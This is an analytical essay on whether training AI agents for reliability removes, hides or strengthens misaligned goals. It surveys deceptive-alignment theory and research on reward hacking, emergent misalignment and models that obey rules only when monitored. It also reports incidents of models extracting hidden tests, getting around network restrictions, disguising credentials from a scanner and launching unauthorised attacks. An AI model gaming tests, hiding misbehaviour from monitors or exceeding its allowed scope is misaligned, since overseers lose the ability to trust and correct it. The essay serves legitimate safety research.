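Suppose a bookkeeping agent sometimes marks an account as reconciled when the figures don't match, and its developer penalises every false report it catches. The agent could learn to report honestly, to report honestly only where someone is likely to check, or to alter the figures until they match. In each case the developer catches fewer false reports, so the agent looks more reliable.

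Some people expect training for reliability to remove an agent's unwanted goals, others expect it to leave them in place, and others expect it to strengthen them.

### Why customers might teach agents to respect intent

Customers stop paying for an agent that ignores instructions, takes unauthorised steps or misreports its work, so developers who want to keep them have to train out these habits along with ordinary mistakes. Customers' requests also vary too much for an agent to learn a separate rule for each, so the most successful agent may be one that works out what the customer wants and does it. If this becomes a general habit, the agent will keep doing it when nobody is checking.

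*The case for a negative alignment tax*, a post on LessWrong, makes the economic part of this argument. An alignment tax is the money or performance a developer gives up to make a system aligned. The tax is negative when a technique improves both alignment and capability, so even a developer that cares only about capability has a reason to use it.

The alignment researcher Jan Leike is optimistic about the training itself. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), he recalls that it wasn't obvious models would stay aligned as developers scaled up reinforcement learning, because agents might learn to pursue their own goals and deceive people. Early models heavily trained this way did show worrying behaviour, such as gaming tests, but he thinks alignment increasingly looks solvable.

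The argument is easier to make if alignment is defined modestly. *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* defines it as "robust reasonable compliance" rather than love of humanity. By that definition, an agent that reliably follows reasonable instructions would be mostly aligned. But the essay also says that AI safety will not be solved on its own, so it doesn't support leaving the problem to the market.

Pressure could also come from outside the market. A commenter on Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Want to win the AGI race?* takes him to mean that governments, the press and perhaps industry standards will make it almost impossible to release a very powerful unaligned model. That would require that the public recognise the danger in time and that someone be able to detect misalignment.

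The argument's main weakness is that customers can punish only what they notice. In *What is the alignment problem?* (2022), Leike says the hard part of alignment is aligning AI on tasks that people struggle to evaluate. AI progress produces more of these tasks without making people any better at judging them. *Discovering alignment windfalls reduces AI risk* separates safety work that pays for itself from work that doesn't. For example, a company that cares only about situations like those in training has no need to look for a "sleeper agent", a model that behaves well until something triggers it to misbehave. The Gradient's *The Artificiality of Alignment* (2023) also questions whether methods shaped by the need to sell products are suited to preventing catastrophe.

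The argument succeeds only if good behaviour on checked work carries over to unchecked work. An agent penalised for the false reports that customers caught would also have to stop making the ones they would never catch.

### Why an agent with other aims might behave well

Rewarding good results can't always distinguish the right goal from a wrong one. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) describes an imaginary training environment in which pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and nothing else turns it on. A system that wants the lamp on will behave the same there as one that wants to press the button. Similarly, a bookkeeping agent that wants accurate accounts and one that wants approval may do the same thing on every account that someone checks.

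An agent with the wrong goal can have a reason to behave well in training, which Hubinger and colleagues call deceptive alignment. In their example, a developer wants an agent on a small grid to go to corner A, but the agent's goal is to reach corner B as often as possible. The agent will make five trips, and the developer can change its goal only during the first two. If it goes to B on the first trip, the developer changes its goal and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A twice and then to B, it reaches B three times. We should therefore expect this agent to have a perfect record in training.

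Deceptive alignment requires that an agent have a goal extending beyond the current round of training, have some idea of what the training rewards, and expect the corrections to end. An agent whose goal doesn't extend that far has no reason to hold back, so it will misbehave in training, where the developer can correct it. Many bad habits may be like this. For example, if a bookkeeping agent reports false matches because finished accounts earned rewards, and it has no further plan, ordinary correction may well fix the habit.

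Even if the agent on the grid can't tell which trip it is on, and so doesn't know when the corrections have ended, it still has a reason to behave well some of the time. Its best strategy is then to head for B with a probability of about 61% on each trip. Its developer would usually catch it during training, but about 15% of the time it would go to A on both of the first two trips and escape correction.

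If all three conditions hold, further training may barely change the agent's goal. When an agent cooperates fully to avoid correction, its own goal has almost no effect on its behaviour, so training has little to act on. Hubinger and colleagues describe the goal as "crystallizing". If the agent does make a mistake, training might correct its goal, or it might only improve its planning until it makes no detectable mistakes. Deception also takes extra computation, so training might favour an agent that simply wants what training rewards, though the extra computation could be small on a complex task.

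Ajeya Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures* (2022) applies similar reasoning to a company selling AI. Cotra imagines a model called Alex that can automate scientific research. The company rewards Alex largely on human judgement, penalises bad behaviour, trains it in situations that tempt it to misbehave and tests whether the bad behaviour returns. Cotra expects this to fix everyday problems, including erratic acts such as deleting an entire codebase, and to make Alex fit to sell. But Alex may behave well only because doing so earns reward, which she calls "playing the training game". If the company catches Alex trying to gain control, she expects that penalising it will make it more patient.

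*The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* describes this process as a ratchet, in which developers end up with a model that is more patient or harder to detect each time they catch and punish misbehaviour.

Cotra's argument is about models far more powerful than a bookkeeping agent, at a company that takes only the most obvious precautions against a takeover. She chose these assumptions to isolate the problem, and she isn't confident in her conclusion.

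Rabanser and colleagues warn that an agent can be consistent, robust and calibrated while pursuing goals its user doesn't share, though they don't predict deception. They also worry that firms will treat good reliability scores as enough reason to deploy an agent. A 99% pass rate on checked tasks is no evidence that an agent has the right goal if an agent with the wrong goal would pass just as many.

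### How rewarding finished work could strengthen misalignment

An imperfect check sometimes rewards bad work. Suppose a check accepts 20% of wrong outputs, like the weaker verifier in the earlier example, and an agent meets a task it can't do. The agent earns nothing by admitting this but gets the full reward one time in five by faking a result, so training will tend to strengthen faking. A penalty for detected fakes prevents this only if it exceeds a quarter of the reward. If the agent improves until half its fakes pass, the penalty has to exceed the whole reward.

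*AI incompetence often comes from misalignment* argues that misalignment already explains many failures that look like clumsiness. A coding agent that rewrites the tests so its program passes could leave them alone, but training taught it to make tests pass, which is not always the same as writing the code a user wants.

Human evaluators can reward the wrong behaviour too. Cotra points out that when evaluators hold a false belief, a model gets more reward for repeating it than for telling the truth. A model managing a supply chain might sacrifice protection against rare shortages to improve daily efficiency, because people notice only the efficiency. Even a model that started with the goal of helping would get less reward for pursuing that goal openly than for exploiting such errors.

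Pressure to perform well may also favour a simpler goal over the right one. Hubinger and colleagues compare this with evolution. A child avoids stubbing a toe because it hurts. Avoiding pain is a good substitute for the real goal of having descendants, and it takes much less thought than working out that an injury might slightly reduce the chance of having children twenty years later. Similarly, an agent that aims to pass tests has less to work out than one that aims to do whatever its user would want.

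Reliability also helps an agent carry out any plan, including a harmful one. If a deliberate deviation takes ten steps and the agent gets each step right 90% of the time, it succeeds in 35% of attempts. At 99% per step, it succeeds in 90% of attempts, so the harm grows even if the goal is no stronger.

This argument is much weaker where checks are sound or where training also rewards honesty. In the example with a 20% false acceptance rate, giving the agent a fifth of the full reward for admitting failure would cancel the average gain from faking. But too much credit would teach the agent to give up on hard tasks.

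### Whether fewer errors expose misalignment

Suppose an agent deviates on purpose in 20 of every 1,000 tasks, and training removes random errors without changing that number. The table shows what reviewers would expect to see, assuming they recognise every failure.

| Random errors per 1,000 tasks | Tasks reviewed | Failures seen | Deliberate deviations seen | Deliberate share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
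| 200 | 1,000 | 220 | 20 | 9% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 30 | 20 | 67% |
| 10 | 50 | 1.5 | 1 | 67% |

With 200 random errors, the deliberate deviations are easy to miss. The number of errors would vary between about 175 and 225 by chance alone, so a total of 220 would not look unusual. With ten random errors, chance would rarely produce more than 17, so a total of 30 would stand out. Most of those 30 errors would also have the same cause.

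But a more reliable agent also gives the firm a reason to review less. If the firm checks a random 5% of tasks, reviewers will see one deliberate deviation on average, which isn't enough to reveal a pattern, and more than a third of the time they will see none.

Which effect is larger depends partly on how many failures investigators have time to diagnose, since finding out why a task failed usually takes longer than seeing that it did. Suppose they can diagnose only 30 failures per 1,000 tasks. When there were 220 failures, a random 30 would have included about three deliberate deviations. After the improvement, investigators would find about as many if the firm still reviewed 14% of tasks, the same share of the old failures that they could diagnose (30 out of 220). They would find more if the firm reviewed a larger share of tasks, and fewer if it reviewed a smaller one. If investigators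 could already diagnose every failure, any cut in review would reduce the number of deliberate deviations they find.

A larger volume of work can compensate for reviewing a smaller share of it. At 20,000 tasks, checking 5% would again find about 20 deliberate deviations among 30 failures, but about 380 other deliberate deviations would have gone unreviewed.

It also matters whether people would notice a deviation without review. A customer will notice a missing database anyway, and fewer random errors make such cases easier to investigate. A false report may be discovered only if someone checks it, so the loss of review matters more.

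These figures also assume that the agent can't predict which tasks the firm will check. If it can, it may deviate only on tasks that won't be checked, and reviewers will miss those deviations even if random errors are rare. Even when the agent can't predict the checks, reviewing less weakens its incentive to behave. *Alignment as equilibrium design* studies alignment through the economics of incentives and correction. In Gary Becker's standard economic model of crime, an offender weighs the gain against the chance and size of a punishment. By that reasoning, if the chance of detection falls from 100% to 5%, the penalty must be 20 times as large to deter the same deviation.

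### What each view predicts

Cotra notes that people on both sides could cite the same evidence for years. If developers train out a bad behaviour and it doesn't return in later tests, the agent may have learned what they intended, or it may have learned to anticipate the tests. Developers also can't safely test a powerful model by giving it a real opportunity to take control.

In a more practical test, the developer would secretly audit tasks that the agent believes nobody will check, and compare the results from before and after training. Suppose that before training the agent deliberately deviates in 20 of every 1,000 tasks, whether or not it expects a check. The numbers below are invented to show how the predictions differ.

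| Effect of training on unwanted goals | Deviations caught by the usual checks | Deviations found by the secret audit | Further prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removes them | 2 | 2 | Kinds of misconduct that the developer never penalised also become rarer |
| Leaves them in place | 2 | 20 | Deviations return once the agent believes that checks have ended |
| Strengthens them | 2 | 60 | Agents trained with weaker checks deviate more than agents trained with sound ones |

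The usual checks give the same result in all three cases, so only the audit can distinguish between them. An increase in the unwanted goals the audit detects is stronger evidence than a decrease, because an agent that recognises the audit as a test may behave well during it. Training would then seem to have removed goals that it had left in place.

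## Evidence on what training for reliability does

Some laboratory experiments come close to secretly auditing an agent's unchecked work. Researchers train a model on a known reward, then test it in situations the reward didn't cover. Most of these experiments reward passing tests or following a rule. A model can get better at either without becoming better calibrated or doing less harm when it fails, so the results are only indirect evidence about training for reliability.

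### Cheating that spreads

In November 2025 Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a study of models that learned to game coding tasks in the company's own training environments. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) describes how the study worked. The models learned from hints in their instructions, or from documents in an earlier stage of training, about ways to pass the tests without solving the problem, such as ending the program before any test could run. Reinforcement learning then taught them to cheat by rewarding them for passing.

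*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reports that, on tests unrelated to coding, the models also reasoned about undesirable goals, cooperated with malicious actors and tried to subvert oversight. Researchers call this "emergent misalignment", meaning that training in one narrow bad habit produces many other kinds of bad behaviour.

Training models to cheat in low-stakes ways can lead them to cheat elsewhere. *School of Reward Hacks* (2025) trained models on a large set of harmless examples of cheating. According to the summary in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), the models then cheated in new settings and in some cases behaved harmfully on unrelated tasks. The models learned from demonstrations, according to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), so the study doesn't show that ordinary rewards would teach models to cheat.

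Jose and Stastny repeated the Anthropic experiment with Llama-3.3-70B, an open model. They altered the tests for 103 coding problems so that a correct program would fail, and the instructions hinted at ways to cheat. Models that learned to cheat were doing so almost every time by the end of training, and their misalignment scores rose at about the same time as their cheating. The score averages ten measures of bad behaviour, including whether the model uses blackmail to stop its company from installing a monitoring system and whether it frames a colleague for breaking the law. Models trained in a version of the environment without loopholes were less misaligned.

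This is what we would expect if training can strengthen unwanted goals. It is fairly strong evidence that rewarding successful cheating can give a model bad tendencies it didn't have before, but much weaker evidence about ordinary training, where most tests are right and nobody tells the model how to cheat.

The effect also varies between models. Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce the Anthropic results with four open models. When the instructions described the cheats but told the models not to use them, all four still learned to cheat under most training settings. But the wider misalignment was inconsistent. Olmo 32B framed its colleague in 27% of trials after one of these runs, while GPT-OSS-120B barely changed. When the researchers combined the hints with training documents about cheating, GPT-OSS-120B learned to cheat and became less misaligned than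 before.

### Telling a model that it may cheat

Anthropic found that telling a model during training that cheating is acceptable, a method called "inoculation prompting", prevented most of the spread. The model still learns to cheat, but it no longer learns that it is the sort of model that breaks rules. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the method reduced misalignment by 75% to 90% in Anthropic's study, and that the company has started using it to train Claude.

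Jose and Stastny similarly found that models that had permission to cheat were about as well aligned as models that never learned to cheat. Golechha and colleagues found no clear benefit from inoculation prompts. In their test on a small model, runs with these prompts had the highest rates of two kinds of misconduct.

Where inoculation works, a model trained with it can cheat on nearly every task and get the same score as a model trained without it, yet be much less misaligned. But inoculation doesn't help the customer, who still gets a broken program. Removing the loopholes addresses both problems, but the developer has to find them first.

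Before the model learned to cheat, Jose and Stastny also trained it on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented cheating as a useful way for developers to find flaws in their tests. The model then described cheating favorably and defended this view when challenged. But these statements would have misled a developer who relied on them, because the model became more misaligned after learning to cheat than models without this preparation. Its four runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the five runs without the documents.

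### Whether later training removes the problem or hides it

Developers usually follow task training with safety training, in which people or other models reward good answers. Anthropic tried this, with chat-like prompts, on models that had learned to cheat. According to Dubiński and colleagues, misalignment fell to zero on tests that resembled ordinary chat, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests in which the model acted as an agent. Good behaviour carried over to situations similar to the training prompts, but much less to the work firms want agents to do.

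Dubiński and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained on examples instead of rewards. They trained GPT-4o on a mixture of ordinary helpful answers and code with undisclosed security flaws. Even when the flawed code made up 90% of the mixture, the model gave misaligned answers to standard test questions less than 0.4% of the time. The questions had nothing to do with programming, but the researchers then asked the model to format its answers like code, which made them resemble the flawed examples. With this format, 22.3% of answers were misaligned even when only 20% of the training mixture was flawed code.

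Training on the ordinary answers after the flawed code, instead of alongside it, gave more reassuring results. After training on 10,000 ordinary answers, only 0.41% of the model's answers to the code-like questions were misaligned. That was still about ten times the rate on the standard questions, but for most purposes the retraining had worked. This one result favours the view that training removes unwanted tendencies, at least when the developer has plenty of good examples and trains on them last.

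Inoculation can leave hidden triggers too. GPT-4.1 was trained to give false answers to trivia questions, with an instruction that explained the behaviour. When the same instruction appeared in testing, 21.6% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned if it had trained on another model's answers, and 11.6% if it had trained on its own. In a different experiment, an instruction that said the opposite of the original could also trigger the unwanted behaviour. Adding written reasoning to the training examples reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 18.4% to 3.1% in another model, DeepSeek-V3.1.

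Anthropic's inoculation experiments used reinforcement learning with written reasoning, which may be why they went better. Dubiński and colleagues didn't test reinforcement learning, and they chose their triggers knowing exactly what was in the training data. Someone without that knowledge might never find those triggers. These results are moderate evidence that training can stop unwanted behaviour from appearing in the usual tests without removing it. The model may have learned one habit for chat and another for code, so the results don't show that it is hiding anything on purpose.

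### A model that follows the rule only when watched

In *Training Natural Schemers*, Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to deliberate concealment. They trained Kimi K2.6, an open model, to want to help as many people as possible over time, to treat rules as a means to an end, and to understand how monitoring works. The training included no examples of the model behaving differently when watched. They then had it work for companies whose rules made it less helpful to some users.

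| Job | Company rule | Followed the rule when monitored, before reward training | Followed it when unmonitored, before reward training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Recommend the paid plan, even to users who need only the free one | 9.9% | 0% |
| Answering questions | Send questions about sensitive topics to a weaker model | 19.4% | 1.4% |
| Programming | Skip certain code errors for users who don't pay | 1.0% | 0% |

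The researchers next rewarded the model for doing its tasks well and following the rule. Every training run was monitored, and the model could tell this from a file in its working environment. A model that followed the rule only when monitored would therefore earn the same reward as one that always followed it.

After reward training, the gap between monitored and unmonitored compliance was 43 to 95 percentage points, up from 1 to 18. Even before this training, the model's written reasoning in one sales conversation considered whether overcharging a charity was worse than being taken out of service and helping nobody in future. After training, the model wrote this sort of reasoning about oversight in 92% to 100% of the cases where it complied under monitoring, up from 2% to 26%.

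The reward training changed the model's behaviour under monitoring, where it had broken the rule openly before and now mostly followed it. Without monitoring, the model broke the rule almost every time even before the training, so that rate could hardly rise. Mitrani Hadida and colleagues describe this as training that amplifies scheming, but the result is better evidence that training leaves an unwanted goal in place and hides it than that training makes the goal stronger. In the job with the 95-point gap, the model can have followed the rule in at most 5% of unmonitored runs, so almost none of its new obedience carried over to them, but in the job with the 43-point gap it could have followed the rule in up to 57% of unmonitored runs.

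The effect of the reward training depended greatly on the goals the model started with. A control model without the implanted goals received the same training, and in two of the three jobs its behaviour didn't depend on whether it was monitored. In the third job its behaviour depended somewhat on monitoring, but its reasoning was mostly about following company policy. For a model without a conflicting goal, rewarding good behaviour on checked work mostly taught good behaviour in general, as the optimistic view predicts.

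The experiment is good evidence that this kind of hiding is possible, but the researchers made several choices that favoured it. They expected training to amplify whichever motive was most common, so they worded the requests so that the model would already reason about oversight in many of the cases where it complied. They also told the model that breaking the rule could halt its deployment. The effect appeared fully in one other model and partly in a second, but not in Nemotron models. It carried over to other jobs in the experiment, but not to a separate test of whether models scheme to preserve themselves.

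A developer might prevent the problem by including training runs designed to make the model believe nobody is watching. If the model did believe this, the two strategies would earn different rewards.

### When a model knows it is being tested

In September 2025 Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, and OpenAI published a study in which they trained models not to take covert actions. The measured rate of covert actions fell, which supports the view that training can remove unwanted behaviour. But models may behave better when they recognise a test, so the reduction could be smaller in real use.

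Golechha and colleagues found some support for this explanation. They retested a model that had become misaligned by learning to cheat, adding various sentences to its instructions. Telling the model that it was being tested reduced its misalignment more than telling it to behave well did. In one test, the model behaved well every time its written reasoning explicitly mentioned the test. The researchers have little confidence in the effect because the samples were small and a second model, which had never learned to cheat, became slightly more misaligned when told about the test.

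Mitrani Hadida and colleagues checked for the same problem and found almost no sign that their model detected that it was being tested, before or after the reward training. This objection therefore applies less to their results, although a model may detect a test without mentioning it.

### Cheating in the measured success rate

Commercial models cheat on tests too. In June 2026, METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher detected cheating rate than any other public model METR had evaluated with its standard scaffold. In one task, the model hid code in its early submissions to reveal the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

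The model's 50% time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR treats these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these estimates robust. The highest is about 24 times the lowest, a gap equal to a year and a half of progress at one doubling every four months. A developer that measured reliability by the uncorrected success rate would greatly overestimate how well the agent would work for customers, and training on that rate would reward cheating as well as real work.

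The finding shows that heavy commercial training had not removed the model's habit of cheating. It is only weak evidence that training strengthens unwanted goals, because METR did not test the same model before and after a particular stage of training. METR also notes that the wording of its tasks and instructions may affect how often models cheat.

METR found it reassuring that the model misbehaved openly. OpenAI had avoided training the model's written reasoning to look good, so the model had less pressure to conceal what it was doing, and the company's monitoring had caught a number of incidents. The incidents OpenAI shared included attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR says it could become more worried if future models misbehave much less, since they may have learned to avoid detection.

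OpenAI reviewed METR's report before publication under a confidentiality agreement and could have blocked conclusions that relied on its private information. METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

### Longer tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes misconduct that the company's earlier tests had missed. OpenAI had trained an internal model to keep working for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped and went back to the user when they ran into a restriction, but the new model often kept trying to get around it.

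In one case, OpenAI told the model to post its results only on Slack, the messaging service the company uses, although the benchmark's instructions were to post them publicly on GitHub. The model spent about an hour looking for a weakness in the restrictions on its internet access, found one and posted the results on GitHub. In another case, it disguised a login credential so that a security scanner wouldn't recognise it, and told the user it was doing this to get past the scanner.

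The first case began with conflicting instructions, which an agent could misread without having an unwanted aim. Spending an hour defeating a restriction is harder to explain as a mistake. According to OpenAI, earlier models had also tried to post on GitHub but gave up. The new model may have had the same goals and been better at achieving them. This supports the argument that an agent that finishes more of what it starts can do more harm, but it is little evidence that the new model's goals were stronger.

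OpenAI found that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long runs. It trained the model to remember them, which is the closest its account comes to training for reliability, and the model stayed aligned for longer. This result favours the optimistic view, since training an ordinary skill also made the agent respect its limits. But OpenAI gives no figures, and forgetting an instruction is a lack of skill. Better memory probably wouldn't help an agent that remembers a restriction and decides to get around it.

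OpenAI also added monitoring that covers a whole run instead of one action at a time. When it replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct. The company says it has seen no serious circumvention since restoring access. Because OpenAI changed the training and the monitoring together, it is impossible to tell from this improvement how much the training contributed.

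In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation gained access to the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

After that incident, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised scope. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September announcement of the model, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards and GPT-6 Astra 0%. Taken alone, this result strongly supports the view that developers can train such behaviour away.

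The UK AI Security Institute tested the same two models in a different simulation and found the opposite trend. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, GPT-6 Astra carried out an unauthorised attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra sometimes reasoned that an action was out of scope but went ahead on the grounds that it was harmless or not explicitly forbidden. It ran without its standard safeguards in these tests and may have detected that they were simulated.

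The two tests measure different things, so both results may be right. A developer that builds a test from a known incident will probably also work hard to prevent that kind of incident, and the improvement may not extend to other kinds. Training may have fixed the conduct OpenAI was checking but left a more general tendency in place. The rise may also partly reflect skill, if the more capable model completed attacks that the older one tried and failed to carry out.

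OpenAI then planned to release an improved version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that the company had dropped this plan after internal tests. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model was better at avoiding "laziness", OpenAI's word for stopping before a task is complete. It also reports that the model was worse at asking for permission and staying within its authorised scope, and that it described its own work less accurately. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that it showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor.

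Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI had to choose between a more persistent model and one that avoided unauthorised actions. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, described "a trade-off" in safety and alignment work. An agent that gives up less often is more reliable in one sense, but here that improvement came with worse conduct. This counts against the strong form of the optimistic view, in which making agents better at their work also makes them respect what people want.

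The case is only weak evidence that training for persistence caused the misconduct. OpenAI had not established the cause when it cancelled the release, and the reports give no failure rates. The cancellation also gives some support to the optimistic view, because OpenAI held the model back for overstepping its limits despite strong commercial reasons to release it. However, OpenAI's own testers found the problem before any customer could complain about it.

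A later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) relays OpenAI's claim that the model answered 62.5% of the questions in one spreadsheet benchmark correctly on all five attempts. This result measures consistency directly, but it can't show whether OpenAI fixed the problems with scope and honesty.

Most of this evidence about commercial models comes from OpenAI itself or from outsiders who needed its cooperation. OpenAI's reports of failures are more credible than its reports of successful fixes, because a company has little to gain from inventing flaws in its own product.

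### Training for consistency or calibration alone

None of these studies rewards a model only for being consistent or well calibrated and then tests its goals. Such rewards could have quite different effects from rewards for finished work.

Rewarding an agent only for doing the same thing every time would strengthen whichever behaviour was already more common. If q is the share of runs in which an agent fakes a result on some task, a measure like the Princeton team's score for outcome consistency would give the agent (2q − 1)². An agent that fakes results in 30% of runs could raise its score by faking less often, but one that fakes them in 70% of runs could raise its score by faking more often.

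What an agent learns from calibration training depends on how its work is checked. Suppose an agent solves 60% of its tasks and fakes the rest, and a check accepts all the correct results and 20% of the fakes. The check then passes 68% of the agent's work. If the developer scores the agent's confidence against the check's results, the agent learns to report an average confidence of 68%, although only 60% of its work is correct. On a task it knows it has faked, it learns to report 20% confidence instead of zero. It has learned to predict whether the check will accept its work, which it would also need to know to get away with faking. A check that rejected every fake would reward the agent for admitting that its faked work was wrong.

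To separate these effects, a developer could train three groups of copies of one model, rewarding one group for passing tests, another for consistency, and the third for calibration. Half the copies in each group would train with sound checks and half with checks that sometimes accept bad work. The developer would then compare how the copies behave on tasks that appear unmonitored. If behaviour got worse only in the copies trained with weak checks, the checks would be the cause. If it also got worse in copies trained for consistency with sound checks, that would be direct evidence that training for reliability can itself strengthen unwanted behaviour.
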